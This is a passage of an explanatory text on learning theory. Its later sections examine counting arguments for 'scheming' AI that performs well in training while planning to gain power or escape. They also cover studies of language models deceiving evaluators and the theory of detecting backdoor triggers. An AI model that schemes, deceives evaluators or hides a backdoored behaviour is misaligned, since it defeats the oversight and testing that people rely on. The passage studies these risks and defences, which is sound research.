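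- **Noisy linear equations modulo a larger number.** Theorists use this problem, *learning with errors*, to prove that various classes are hard to learn. Anthropic's Claude models found a quantum algorithm for some variants with extra algebraic structure, which Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* identifies as Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. It is faster than earlier methods only at key sizes far beyond those in use. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, three companion papers raised the company's confidence in the unstructured versions.
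- **Older public-key cryptography.** On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the systems. In 1989 Kearns and Leslie Valiant based the first proofs that formulas are hard to learn on problems such as factoring, and the announcement leaves it unclear whether those problems are affected.

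### Learning with a computer program

A stricter condition requires the learner to be a program. The fundamental theorem allows the learner to be any function from samples to hypotheses, even one that no program can compute.

The *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops, provides an example. Suppose all programs are numbered, and for each program $i$ that stops after exactly $s$ steps, the class contains a function that gives label 1 only to the inputs $2i$ and $2s+1$. The class has VC dimension at most 2, since no function in it gives label 1 to three inputs. If every training example is the input $2i$ with label 1, a learner that must return the best function in the class has to find one that gives $2i$ label 1 whenever one exists, so it has to determine whether program $i$ stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every $i$.

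The difficulty disappears if the learner may return functions from outside the class, because it can memorise which inputs have label 1. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, found a class that no program learns even with that freedom, although its VC dimension is finite and a program can list its functions. *Find a witness or shatter* (2023) constructs such a class whose Littlestone dimension is also finite.

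The same paper also gives the condition for learners that may return any computable function. If a class has VC dimension $d$, any $d+1$ inputs have a labelling that the class cannot produce. The *effective VC dimension* is the smallest $k$ for which a program can find such a labelling for any $k+1$ inputs. A computable learner of this kind exists if and only if the effective VC dimension is finite. For thresholds, the program only needs to label the lower of two inputs 1 and the higher 0.

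### Learning curves on a fixed source

The guarantees so far use the worst data source for each sample size, which can make learning look slower than it is on any one source. Suppose a learner is wrong about a single input that has probability $p$, until that input appears in the sample. Its average true error is

$$p\,(1-p)^m.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and 1,000 examples, the error is about $4\times10^{-7}$. The worst source for that many examples has $p \approx 0.001$ and an error of about 0.00037. The error on the worst source for each $m$ falls only as $1/m$, although the error on every fixed source falls exponentially.

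In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet and colleagues (2020) therefore ask how fast the error falls when the source stays fixed and the sample grows. One learner must still handle every source that some function in the class fits, but the constants in the rate may depend on the source. They prove that the best learning curve for a class is always exponential, proportional to $1/m$ or arbitrarily slow.

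Two kinds of threshold show the difference. Both classes below are infinite, with VC dimension 1 and infinite Littlestone dimension.

If the inputs and cutoffs are whole numbers, the earlier threshold method makes no errors once the sample contains the smallest input above the cutoff that has positive probability. If that probability is $p$, the method's average error after $m$ examples is at most $(1-p)^m$. If the inputs and cutoffs are real numbers and the source is uniform between 0 and 1, the average error is close to $1/(m+1)$, the typical distance from the cutoff to the nearest example above it. By the theorem, no other learner achieves an exponential rate on every source for real-valued thresholds either.

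With whole numbers, the opponent can force any number of mistakes fixed in advance, but not infinitely many. The learner can predict 0 until its first mistake, which puts an upper bound on the cutoff and leaves only finitely many possibilities. With real numbers, the opponent can keep halving the range of possible cutoffs and force mistakes forever.

A class with infinite VC dimension can still have exponential learning curves. One example divides the inputs into blocks of sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each function labels one block freely and gives 0 to everything else. The class shatters arbitrarily large blocks, so no sample size is enough for every source. But on a fixed source, a learner can predict 0 until it sees a 1 and then memorise the labels in that block. The block is finite, so the error falls exponentially. A class with finite VC dimension can never have an arbitrarily slow curve,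 because the uniform guarantee ensures a rate of order $1/m$.

The rate also depends on the learning rule. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, show that learners that may return any function in the class with no training errors have a fourth possible rate, $\log(m)/m$. Hanneke (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, drops the assumption that some function in the class is perfect and finds four optimal rates for the excess over the lowest possible error: exponential, slightly slower than exponential, faster than $1/\sqrt m$, and arbitrarily slow.

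### A case that depends on the size of infinity

There are more real numbers than whole numbers, but in all these examples the kind of infinity did not determine whether a learner existed. Ben-David and colleagues (2017) found a setting where the kind of infinity does matter in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, published in 2019 as *Learnability can be undecidable*.

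In *estimating the maximum* (EMX), the learner sees an unlabeled random sample from an unknown source and must choose, from a given class of sets, one whose probability is close to the highest possible. Ben-David and colleagues considered the class of all finite sets of numbers between 0 and 1, with sources that put their probability on separate points. The learner must then find a finite set that contains nearly all of the probability. Returning the sample is not enough, because 300 examples from a source spread evenly over a million points cover at most 0.03% of the probability.

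The task is easy for whole numbers. The learner returns every number up to the largest in its sample. With 90 examples, this set contains at least 95% of the probability, with 99% confidence. This is a form of compression because the set depends only on the largest number in the sample. In a *monotone compression scheme*, a fixed number of the examples determine a finite set that contains the whole sample.

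For real numbers, one retained point is not enough. Let $F(x)$ be the finite set that the scheme reconstructs from $x$. For any two numbers $x$ and $y$, either $y$ is in $F(x)$ or $x$ is in $F(y)$. Take infinitely many distinct numbers $a_1, a_2, \ldots$. The union of the sets $F(a_i)$ is countable, so some real number $x$ is in none of them. Every $a_i$ must then be in $F(x)$, which is impossible because $F(x)$ is finite.

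Whether *two* points are enough depends on the *continuum hypothesis*, which states that no set is larger than the whole numbers and smaller than the real numbers. If it is true, one can order the real numbers so that the predecessors of each real number fit in a numbered list. From any sample, the learner keeps the last point in this order, $b$, and the sample point that comes latest in $b$'s list. It returns $b$ and the list up to that point, a finite set that contains the whole sample. By the union-bound argument for compression schemes, about 300 examples are enough for the returned set to contain at least 95% of the probability with 99% confidence.

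If the continuum hypothesis is false, the set of real numbers may be one or more sizes larger, and a compression scheme must retain one more point for each increase in size. If the set is larger than every size reachable in finitely many steps, no fixed number of points is enough. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a learner exists exactly when a compression scheme that retains a fixed number of points exists, so there is no learner in that case.

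Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis. Cohen's method also shows that ZFC allows the set of real numbers to be that large. The axioms therefore do not determine whether this class is learnable. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, prefers "independent" to "undecidable", which usually describes problems, such as the halting problem, that no program can solve in every case.

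Ordinary classification avoids the problem because the VC dimension depends only on how a class labels finite sets of points. Real-valued thresholds have VC dimension 1 whether or not the continuum hypothesis is true. The class of all finite sets, like the class used to memorise papayas, has infinite VC dimension in either case, so no learner can use it to classify well for every data distribution. The problem also does not arise on a computer, which can store only finitely many numbers, because an EMX learner could return all of them.

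## Whether counting possible models predicts deceptive AI

A well-known argument in AI safety says that training will probably produce a deceptive model, because more of the possible models that do well in training are deceptive than honest. An argument is called a *counting argument* if it infers how likely training is to produce a property from how many models have that property. Such an argument needs more than the finite-class bound does, because it is a prediction about what kind of model training will produce, while the bound holds whichever function the learner returns.

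### Carlsmith's two versions

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a *schemer* if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a model must understand that it is in training and have a goal that extends beyond the *episode*, roughly the period over which training rewards its behaviour.

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode. A non-schemer will do well if its goal is gold coins, something that nearly always comes with gold coins, or the reward itself. These are all fairly specific goals. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because collecting coins now may help it pursue that goal later. Many more goals are therefore compatible with scheming.

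The *strict* counting argument goes directly from this larger number to a higher probability. Carlsmith does not rely on it, because it assumes that training is equally likely to select any model that does well, and schemers may differ from other models in ways that affect which ones training selects. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still have gone to a Mexican one because he prefers the food.

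Training may easily overcome even a huge ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals. Suppose the ratio is $2^{100}$ to one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates, 100 extra steps cancel the ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But the extra steps help only if schemers do worse on something that training measures. Carlsmith thinks they might, since a schemer has to put effort into working out why good behaviour serves its plan and looking for chances to escape.

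The *hazy* counting argument is weaker. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith calls this version unprincipled but finds it persuasive. It still relies partly on the variety of goals that could lead to scheming. Hardly anyone would give much weight to the possibility that a model behaves well because it wants its developers to get raises, since only one peculiar goal leads to that. Carlsmith's overall estimate of the probability of scheming is about 25%, for a goal-directed model of somewhat better than human ability that understands its situation and has been trained on varied, long tasks.

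According to a footnote in the report, the space of goals is not well defined and seems to be infinite, so it needs a measure rather than a count. A network on a real computer, though, has finitely many parameter settings, so one could literally count them.

That is true, but a literal count is also a choice of measure, one that weights every setting of the network's parameters equally. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, just over half of the finite values have a magnitude of 1 or more, and nearly a fifth have a magnitude above 1,000. A network drawn evenly from all these settings would therefore have many weights far larger than those training normally starts with.

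### A parody about addition

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to overfitting. Networks that generalise must compute fairly specific functions, while networks that overfit can do anything on new inputs. There are more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by this reasoning training should produce a network that overfits.

Their example is a network from a 2022 experiment that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of input–output tables is

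$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

The 992 training problems fix 992 entries of the table, which leaves about $2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ tables that fit the training data perfectly. One drawn at random would get about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million problems right. Belrose and Pope report that the share of these tables with more than 50% test accuracy was too small for their software to compute. Calculated with logarithms, it is about 1 in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$. The trained networks nevertheless generalised to new problems.

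The difficulty is smaller than these numbers imply, because most of the tables are not in the network's hypothesis class. One table takes about 179 megabytes to store, while a network with a million 16-bit parameters takes 2 megabytes, so it can compute at most about $10^{4{,}800{,}000}$ functions.

A defender of counting might therefore say that networks generalise because they cannot represent the bad tables. Belrose and Pope reply that the poisoned networks fit their training data and fail on new data, so the class does contain some bad fits. They add that the counting argument predicts that wider networks will perform worse, but they usually perform better. The parody refutes the strict inference when one counts functions. Whether it also refutes other counting arguments depends on what they count.

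### Indifference and goals

Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. They say it works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. Applied to all the positions in which a falling die could come to rest, it would predict that dice often balance on a corner. If the only outcomes considered are "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a probability of 50%.

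They conclude that the principle is invalid and that both the strict and hazy arguments fail. There are also "lots of ways" to overfit, so similar reasoning would have given overfitting substantial weight.

Carlsmith accepts that consequence. Before anyone knew how networks behave, it would have been reasonable to give substantial weight to overfitting. Some spreading of probability across the possibilities also seems unavoidable. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and nothing else is known, it seems sensible to give each resident a probability near 1 in 1,000, even though nothing made them equally likely to be the murderer. Carlsmith agrees that good evidence about which models training tends to produce would quickly outweigh such a starting point, so the hazy argument loses force as we learn more about training.

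The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to variables that explain others. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, one could spread probability evenly over goals without spreading it over input–output tables, and the parody would not undermine the argument for scheming.

Belrose and Pope try to block this by attacking the idea that an AI has a "goal slot" separate from the machinery that pursues whatever goal is in it. Machinery that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of information irrelevant to its current goal, and networks usually do better when developers train them as a whole for a task. On their alternative view, which they call *goal reductionism*, saying that an AI has a goal is a way of summarising patterns in its behaviour.

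They also argue that even an explicit internal objective may be a poor guide to what a system does. In their example, a hospital planning system generates many plans with a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system generates a huge number of plans, they expect it to choose ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having staff clean a surgical room constantly and never operate, but not a plan to hack its own server.

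Carlsmith replies that people do act on goals they explicitly represent, as when someone books a flight to New York because they want to be there. An AI that planned this way would have goals in a strong enough sense for the argument. If AIs have goals only in a thinner sense, scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis. The hospital example shows that behaviour can diverge from an internal objective, but not how often it would in a system trained to pursue long-term projects.

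### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had presented counting arguments for deceptive AI, replied that counting functions is never sound. Hubinger said those arguments had always counted parameter settings or algorithms. Only one straight line may fit a set of points, but many programs compute that line because a program can contain any amount of unused code.

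The addition example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose we read every file of a very large fixed length as a program in a prefix-free code. The files that begin with a given $\ell$-bit program, followed by arbitrary bits, make up a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the total. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, the files that begin with it make up a fraction $2^{-1000}$.

A program that overfits could store the whole table of answers. The training problems fix about 14,200 bits of the table, and the remaining $u$ bits are free. There are $2^u$ such programs, each with a share of about $2^{-(14{,}200+u)}$, so their combined share is

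$$2^u \times 2^{-(14{,}200+u)} = 2^{-14{,}200}.$$

The free choices cancel out. The addition program's share is larger by a factor of about $2^{13{,}200}$, so this count predicts generalisation and the parody does not affect it.

The same calculation can be applied to scheming. Suppose the machinery for scheming towards any goal takes $s$ bits, and the goal itself takes $g$. Since any goal will do, all the schemers together have a share of about $2^{-s}$. A non-schemer with $t$ bits of machinery and one particular goal has a share of $2^{-(t+g)}$. Schemers are therefore more common if

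$$s - t < g,$$

that is, if the extra machinery for scheming takes fewer bits than specifying the right goal. In a later exchange about the essay by Belrose and Pope, Steven Byrnes illustrated the advantage of schemers with two strings. "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits come next can serve as the goal.

Neither side of the inequality is known. Carlsmith thinks a schemer's simpler goal saves little program length, because a capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty and human values anyway, so a non-schemer only has to point to the right one. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs this saving, though much of that disadvantage is in performance rather than program length.

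Byrnes argues that deception also requires little extra machinery, because anyone who assumes a very capable AI has already assumed that training produced the ability to plan and deceive. Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computation, but suspects this makes little difference.

### Whether such a count applies to networks

A count over programs may have little to do with neural networks. Belrose objected that a prior over all programs is physically impossible to use and that gradient descent works very differently. Hubinger agreed that it is a poor guide to networks and said its only purpose was to expose the mistake in counting functions. He would prefer to count parameter settings but does not think anyone understands that space well enough to do so.

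*Solomonoff induction* (2026) is similarly cautious about using such a prior to explain why networks generalise. It treats the discovery that networks favour one particular kind of simplicity as only the start of an explanation, which the general theory of induction over programs cannot complete.

Alex Turner, a researcher who had earlier proved theorems about power-seeking AI, agreed that the mistake was to count functions. Repairing the argument would require estimating how much of the parameter space leads to scheming, accounting for the many parameter settings that compute the same function. Turner had seen no such estimate and concluded that the prominent counting arguments provide practically no evidence of scheming.

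Turner also doubted that Hubinger had always been counting parameter settings. In a talk, Hubinger had said that there was essentially only one model of a certain well-aligned type, which would not be true of parameter settings. Hubinger replied that the talk was simplified. But when someone at the talk asked which space Hubinger meant, Hubinger called the correspondence between functions and settings "pretty close" to one to one. It is not close even for the three-input unit, where 28 of the 81 settings compute the same function, so a count of functions cannot replace a count of settings.

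Turner's criticism applies only to the expectation that larger models will become schemers after ordinary pretraining and light training on human feedback. It does not cover systems that developers deliberately train to act as agents. When a commenter described long training on outcomes in rich environments, Turner called this potentially a very bad idea.

That is close to the kind of training behind Carlsmith's 25% estimate. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. The two estimates are partly about different things, so the gap between them is larger than the actual disagreement.

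### Whether overfitting is a fair comparison

Carlsmith also pointed out that some arguments for scheming depend on the path training takes. A model might acquire a long-term goal early on, do well enough in training anyway, and begin to scheme once it understands its situation. Or turning a half-trained model into a schemer might be the easiest way for gradient descent to improve its performance. These arguments also rely partly on the variety of schemer-like goals, and Belrose and Pope quote a passage in which Carlsmith says that some version of the counting argument underlies most of the others. Refuting the counting argument therefore weakens them, but each also relies on a claim about training that has to be addressed separately.

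Another reply is that people had to learn how to prevent overfitting. On this view, the success of today's networks shows that researchers learned to do so, but it is no evidence about a problem they have not yet solved.

The experiments support this only in part. Random cropping and a weight penalty together added only about 3 percentage points to the test accuracy of the convolutional network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, so these usual remedies for overfitting explain little of its success. Even guess-and-check produces networks that generalise to some extent. But researchers chose the architectures over many years by looking at errors on test data, which reveal overfitting. The same trial and error might not work against scheming, because a schemer would try to pass any test of its motives.

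A reviewer of the Belrose and Pope essay cited an experiment that seems closer to the question of goals. In 2023 Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, although a vast number of stranger goals would also have fitted those episodes.

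Byrnes replied that this agent was far too simple to scheme. A system that can scheme could behave well in training whatever its goal, so no set of training examples would rule any goal out. This is a real gap in the analogy, but it also means the counting argument applies only to systems that could already scheme towards an unrelated goal.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares creationist arguments about proteins with claims that AI is almost certain to kill everyone. Creationists calculate that a working protein has, say, a 1 in $10^{77}$ chance of forming at random. But evolution accumulates small changes to proteins that already work. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar, so getting from one to the other is fairly easy. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and human-produced data rather than drawing minds at random from all possible ones.

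The comparison with evolution works well against anyone who reasons from the size of the space of minds. It works less well against Carlsmith, who counts only models that already do well in training. Natural selection can improve a protein because organisms with worse versions leave fewer descendants. But if a schemer and an honest model earn exactly the same reward, the reward cannot favour either of them. The outcome then depends on the preference that breaks the tie among models that fit equally well, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call inductive bias in a narrow sense. If scheming lowers performance even slightly, there is no tie, and the comparison with evolution becomes much stronger.

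### Bertrand's paradox

In May 2026 an online essay revived the debate with a puzzle named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

- Choose both ends of the chord at random on the circle. If one end is at a corner of the triangle, the other must fall on the opposite third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
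- Choose a random point on a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
- Choose a random point inside the circle as the midpoint of the chord. It must fall within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Each method treats all its possibilities as equally likely, but the three methods give different answers. The essay concludes that "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the chord is produced. Similarly, an even spread over possible AI goals depends on how one describes them, and may have little to do with how training produces an AI. The addition example has the same structure, since counting programs instead of tables changes the favored outcome from overfitting to the correct rule.

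One critic replied that the choice of space hardly matters, because friendly goals are rare in almost any space. The critic argued that a tiny fraction of the possible weight settings for a gigantic network might produce a superintelligence, and that a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. Friendly goals would be common only if the measure had a lot of very specific information built into it.

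The essay's author thought that this was a reasonable starting point but that it predicted little. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces clever animals with legs. The author accepted that counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train a system. The critic thought that almost all the work is in figuring out how training changes the odds.

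The critic is probably right that any particular goal is rare under most measures chosen without regard to it. Correct addition is also rare, since it is one table among $10^{430{,}100{,}828}$, and its share was only $2^{-1{,}000}$ even in the count over programs. Training on 992 examples still produced networks that could add, because the examples supplied the specific information that the measure lacked. The important question is whether training supplies enough information about goals, and we can't determine that from the rarity of friendly goals.

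The two debates also concern different sets of models. A model whose only goal is reward during the episode is not a schemer in Carlsmith's sense, but it may not be friendly either, so a proof that friendly models are rare would not show that schemers are common.

### What a sound count would need

A sound count would need a stated measure, evidence that training follows that measure, and a definition of the property being counted. Researchers can already state a measure, but they have tested only in small networks whether training follows one, and they do not agree on a definition of scheming.

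The natural measure is the distribution from which a network's starting weights are drawn. Belrose recommends it but adds that the result would no longer be a counting argument, since it would not rely on indifference. For very wide networks, a Gaussian process gives the probability that random weights produce particular outputs on particular inputs. Hubinger would welcome such a count but expects difficulty connecting these low-level quantities to deception. Belrose knew of no example in 2024. The method Scherlis and Belrose published in 2025 measures the volume around a single trained network. It could compare one schemer with one honest model but would not give the total volume for either kind.

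The work of Pakman and colleagues on networks with binary weights is the most direct test of whether counting weight settings predicts the result of training. Even with 600 MNIST images, gradient descent did clearly better than a typical weight setting that fitted the training data, so a prediction based on a correct count would have been wrong.

The settings also became more tightly concentrated around their most common accuracy as the training set grew. Counting therefore gives a more definite prediction with more data, though not necessarily a correct one. The prediction also came closer to the accuracy that gradient descent achieved. But these experiments tested only accuracy, which is easy to measure, so we can't infer from them whether counting predicts anything like a motive in a trained model.

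Recent tests of scheming in language models measure different properties from the one in Carlsmith's argument. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) tests whether models deceive each other in games. Google's Gemini 2.5 schemed in at most half of the trials in one setting with a less trusting opponent, but schemed frequently when the opponent trusted it completely. In another game, every model deceived an evaluator even though it could have confessed. Whether a model schemes in this sense depends on the situation as well as its parameters, so anyone counting schemers would have to specify the situations and how often a model must deceive to qualify.

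*SchemeArena* (2026) separately examines whether a model schemes on its own, whether it can scheme when given guidance, whether its reasoning about scheming leads to action, and whether it can take such actions without explicit reasoning beforehand. A model could therefore count as a schemer by one criterion and not by another.

Carlsmith's definition raises another difficulty because it depends on why a model behaves well. Belrose and Pope hold that a goal cannot change without changing behaviour in at least one possible situation. If they are right, the function a model computes determines whether it is a schemer, and the count should add up each function's share of the parameter settings. Hubinger wants to count algorithms, and two networks might compute the same function with different algorithms. Belrose doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a network is running. Until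 researchers settle this, two people could agree on every model's parameters and outputs and still disagree about how many of the models are schemers.

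## What size-based guarantees leave open about rare inputs

Every bound so far, whether based on counting functions, labellings or bits, limits an average. A true error of 5% could mean occasional mistakes on all kinds of input, or failure on every input of one kind that makes up 5% of the total. The error rate also counts all mistakes equally, however much harm they do. Suppose ordinary mistakes occur on 5% of inputs and cause 1 unit of harm each, while one input in a million triggers a failure that causes 10 million units. The ordinary mistakes then cause 0.05 units of harm per input on average, and the rare failure causes 10. Eliminating the rare failure would hardly change the error rate, but it would remove more than 99% of the expected harm.

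### One input in a million

Take two functions that agree everywhere except on a set of inputs with total probability $p = 10^{-6}$. Labelled examples can tell them apart only if at least one example comes from that set. The chance that $m$ independent examples all miss it is

$$(1-p)^m \approx e^{-pm}.$$

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, $e^{-pm}$ must be at most 0.05, so

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3.0}{10^{-6}} = 3 \text{ million}.$$

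With 100,000 examples, the chance of a hit is below 10%. If there is no hit, both functions have the same training error, and the learner's choice between them depends entirely on its inductive bias.

Three million examples are enough to choose between two candidates, but a large class needs far more for the same guarantee. For the network with a million 16-bit parameters, the finite-class formula with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 0.05$ gives about 11 trillion examples.

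Testing a finished model takes fewer examples than a size-based guarantee, because the size of the model's class no longer matters. Three million independent tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in a million. But at that rate, a system that answers a billion requests a day would still fail about 1,000 times a day.

All of this assumes that the inputs keep coming from the same source. Suppose a new source $D'$ makes no input more than $r$ times as likely as the old source $D$ did. Each input's contribution to the error can then grow by at most a factor of $r$, so

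$$L_{D'}(h) \le r\,L_D(h).$$

If $r = 100$, a failure rate of one in a million becomes at most one in 10,000. If somebody searches for the failures and sends only those inputs, $r$ is a million and the error rate is 100%. For inputs that $D$ never produces, no finite $r$ exists, and a bound on $L_D$ doesn't limit the error.

### Models that pass the same test

The calculation shows that two models with equal scores could differ on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for such differences in machine learning models of the time. They called a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

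They distinguished underspecification from a problem in the data. One earlier image classifier for skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors draw around lesions they think are cancerous. The marks predicted the label, so any accurate model would use them, and retraining would reproduce the defect. When a problem is underspecified, retraining can produce a model with a different defect, or with none.

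D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard epidemic model, in which each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day at first and stays infectious for $k$ days on average. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/k$, so early data determine only that difference. The settings $\beta = 0.3$, $k = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$, $k = 2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is 30% for the first and under 5% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues plotted a pair of settings with identical fits whose peaks were orders of magnitude apart. Gradient descent found one or the other depending on where it started.

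They also built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each predictor used a different variant from each such group. The predictors did about equally well on British participants but varied much more on non-British ones. The rank correlation between a predictor's performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the one that did best on the British test set would have helped very little with non-British participants.

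Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, differed only in the random seed used to train them. They scored 75.9% on ImageNet, give or take 0.11 points, but the seed affected how well they handled altered images. Unlike the poisoned networks, which researchers had deliberately trained to fail on new data, these copies came from ordinary training and passed the usual test.

The same paper gives a theoretical result about wide networks with a random first layer and a trained second layer. Two such networks with independent first layers have practically the same error on data from the training source, but a small shift of the inputs, chosen to harm one network, can triple its error and leave the other's almost unchanged.

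### Equal outputs and different internals

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply underspecification to AI alignment, which they define as ensuring that an AI system tries to do what a human wants. They start from the fact that many parameter settings have equally low loss. Some of these may solve the training problem with different internal algorithms, and algorithms that agree on the training data may disagree in new situations. Developers mostly try to align models by choosing the training data, such as examples of good answers or human ratings, which affects the internal algorithm only indirectly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests cannot provide enough assurance for widely deployed, generally capable systems, and that alignment requires a theory of how data shape a model's internals.

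They add that training might produce a misaligned solution even if the data do single out the intended one. On small samples, the free-energy formula can favour a region of parameter space with a lower learning coefficient over one with a lower loss, and the favoured region might contain a misaligned solution. The formula describes Bayesian inference, and they present its extension to gradient descent as a hypothesis.

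The experiments by D'Amour and colleagues support the first part of this argument. It is hard to dispute that different internals cause different generalisation, since a network's weights determine all its outputs. It is much less certain that anyone can read the internals well enough to predict behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that this might be intractable, but argue that a shallow, empirical understanding is unlikely to be enough for a dangerous technology.

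Two networks can also have different weights and compute exactly the same function. No test of their outputs could then separate them, and the difference would not matter as long as the weights stayed fixed. It can matter once training resumes. In a model that predicts $abx$ from $x$, the settings $(a,b) = (1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both predict $x$. A small step of gradient descent changes the product $ab$ by an amount proportional to

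$$a^2 + b^2,$$

which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. If both models now have to learn a new slope, the second starts out learning about 50 times as fast.

In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) worked out the same effect for recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next.

Ger and Barak's networks have four lists of weights: one for the input, two for the recurrent connections and one for the output. If the units are linear, the output depends on just four numbers, each measuring how well two of the lists line up. Gradient descent also depends on six others, including the length of each list as a vector. Ger and Barak constructed two networks that shared the first four numbers but differed in some of the other six. The networks had identical internal activity and outputs, even with noise added to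 the input. When both then trained on the same task, only one stalled for a while.

Hidden numbers can also retain traces of past training. With nonlinear units, three of the six numbers affect the output, so only the other three stay hidden. In a simulation with such units, 20 networks each learned one of two tasks, and then all learned the same third task. Even with a little noise added to the measurements, a classifier could identify which task a network had learned first from its hidden numbers. Using the numbers that determine the output, the classifier did no better than chance. Linear networks under plain gradient descent kept no such traces, because a conserved quantity (like $a^2 - b^2$ in the small example) forces the hidden numbers back to their old values when the network relearns an old task.

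These are small simulated networks with an unusually simple pattern of connections, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown. But the result shows why a guarantee about a function does not extend to later training, because training acts on the parameter setting.

### When class size decides whether a defence exists

The VC dimension does matter for one safety problem that involves rare inputs. A *backdoor* is a change to a model that alters its output on a secret input, the *trigger*, and almost nowhere else. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when a defender can recognise the trigger at the moment the model receives it. They describe the problem as a game:

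1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function from a known class.
2. A random draw from the source determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class that differs from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

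The defender may inspect the function and run it on other inputs from the source. With unlimited computation, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning, for a class of large VC dimension $d$, is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ means a quantity between two constant multiples of $d\varepsilon$. A reliable defence therefore exists exactly when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. As in the fundamental theorem, the VC dimension is the only property of the class that matters.

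The defence is to relearn the function from a small sample. The defender labels about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs with the function it received, uses them to predict the label of the suspect input, and compares the prediction with the received function's output. The sample is small enough that, at least four times in five, it contains no input on which the received function differs from the original, so its labels match the original's. The defender repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the output, the input is probably the trigger.

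With enough repetitions, the failure probability in the proof is at most about $15d\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, this bound is 1.5% when $d = 1{,}000$, but it exceeds 1 and is vacuous when $d = 1{,}000{,}000$. On a set of points that the class shatters, the other labels give no information about the suspect point's correct label.

Rarer failures are easier to catch in this setting, even though they are harder to find by random testing. The defender doesn't have to search for the trigger, and a function altered on very few inputs must be unusual for its class.

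The random trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose the original function after seeing the trigger, the defender might do no better than chance, even for the class of single points, which has VC dimension 1.

### Defenders with limited time

This proof's general prediction method takes exponential time. If a class is efficiently learnable, an efficient learner can replace that method, so the class is also efficiently defendable. The converse fails, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random-looking functions that no efficient method can learn. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so an attacker cannot find one close to the original, which makes the class trivial to defend.

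Decision trees are a more natural example of a class that is easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree checks input bits one at a time, following a branch after each check, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can flag any input that reaches a very deep leaf.

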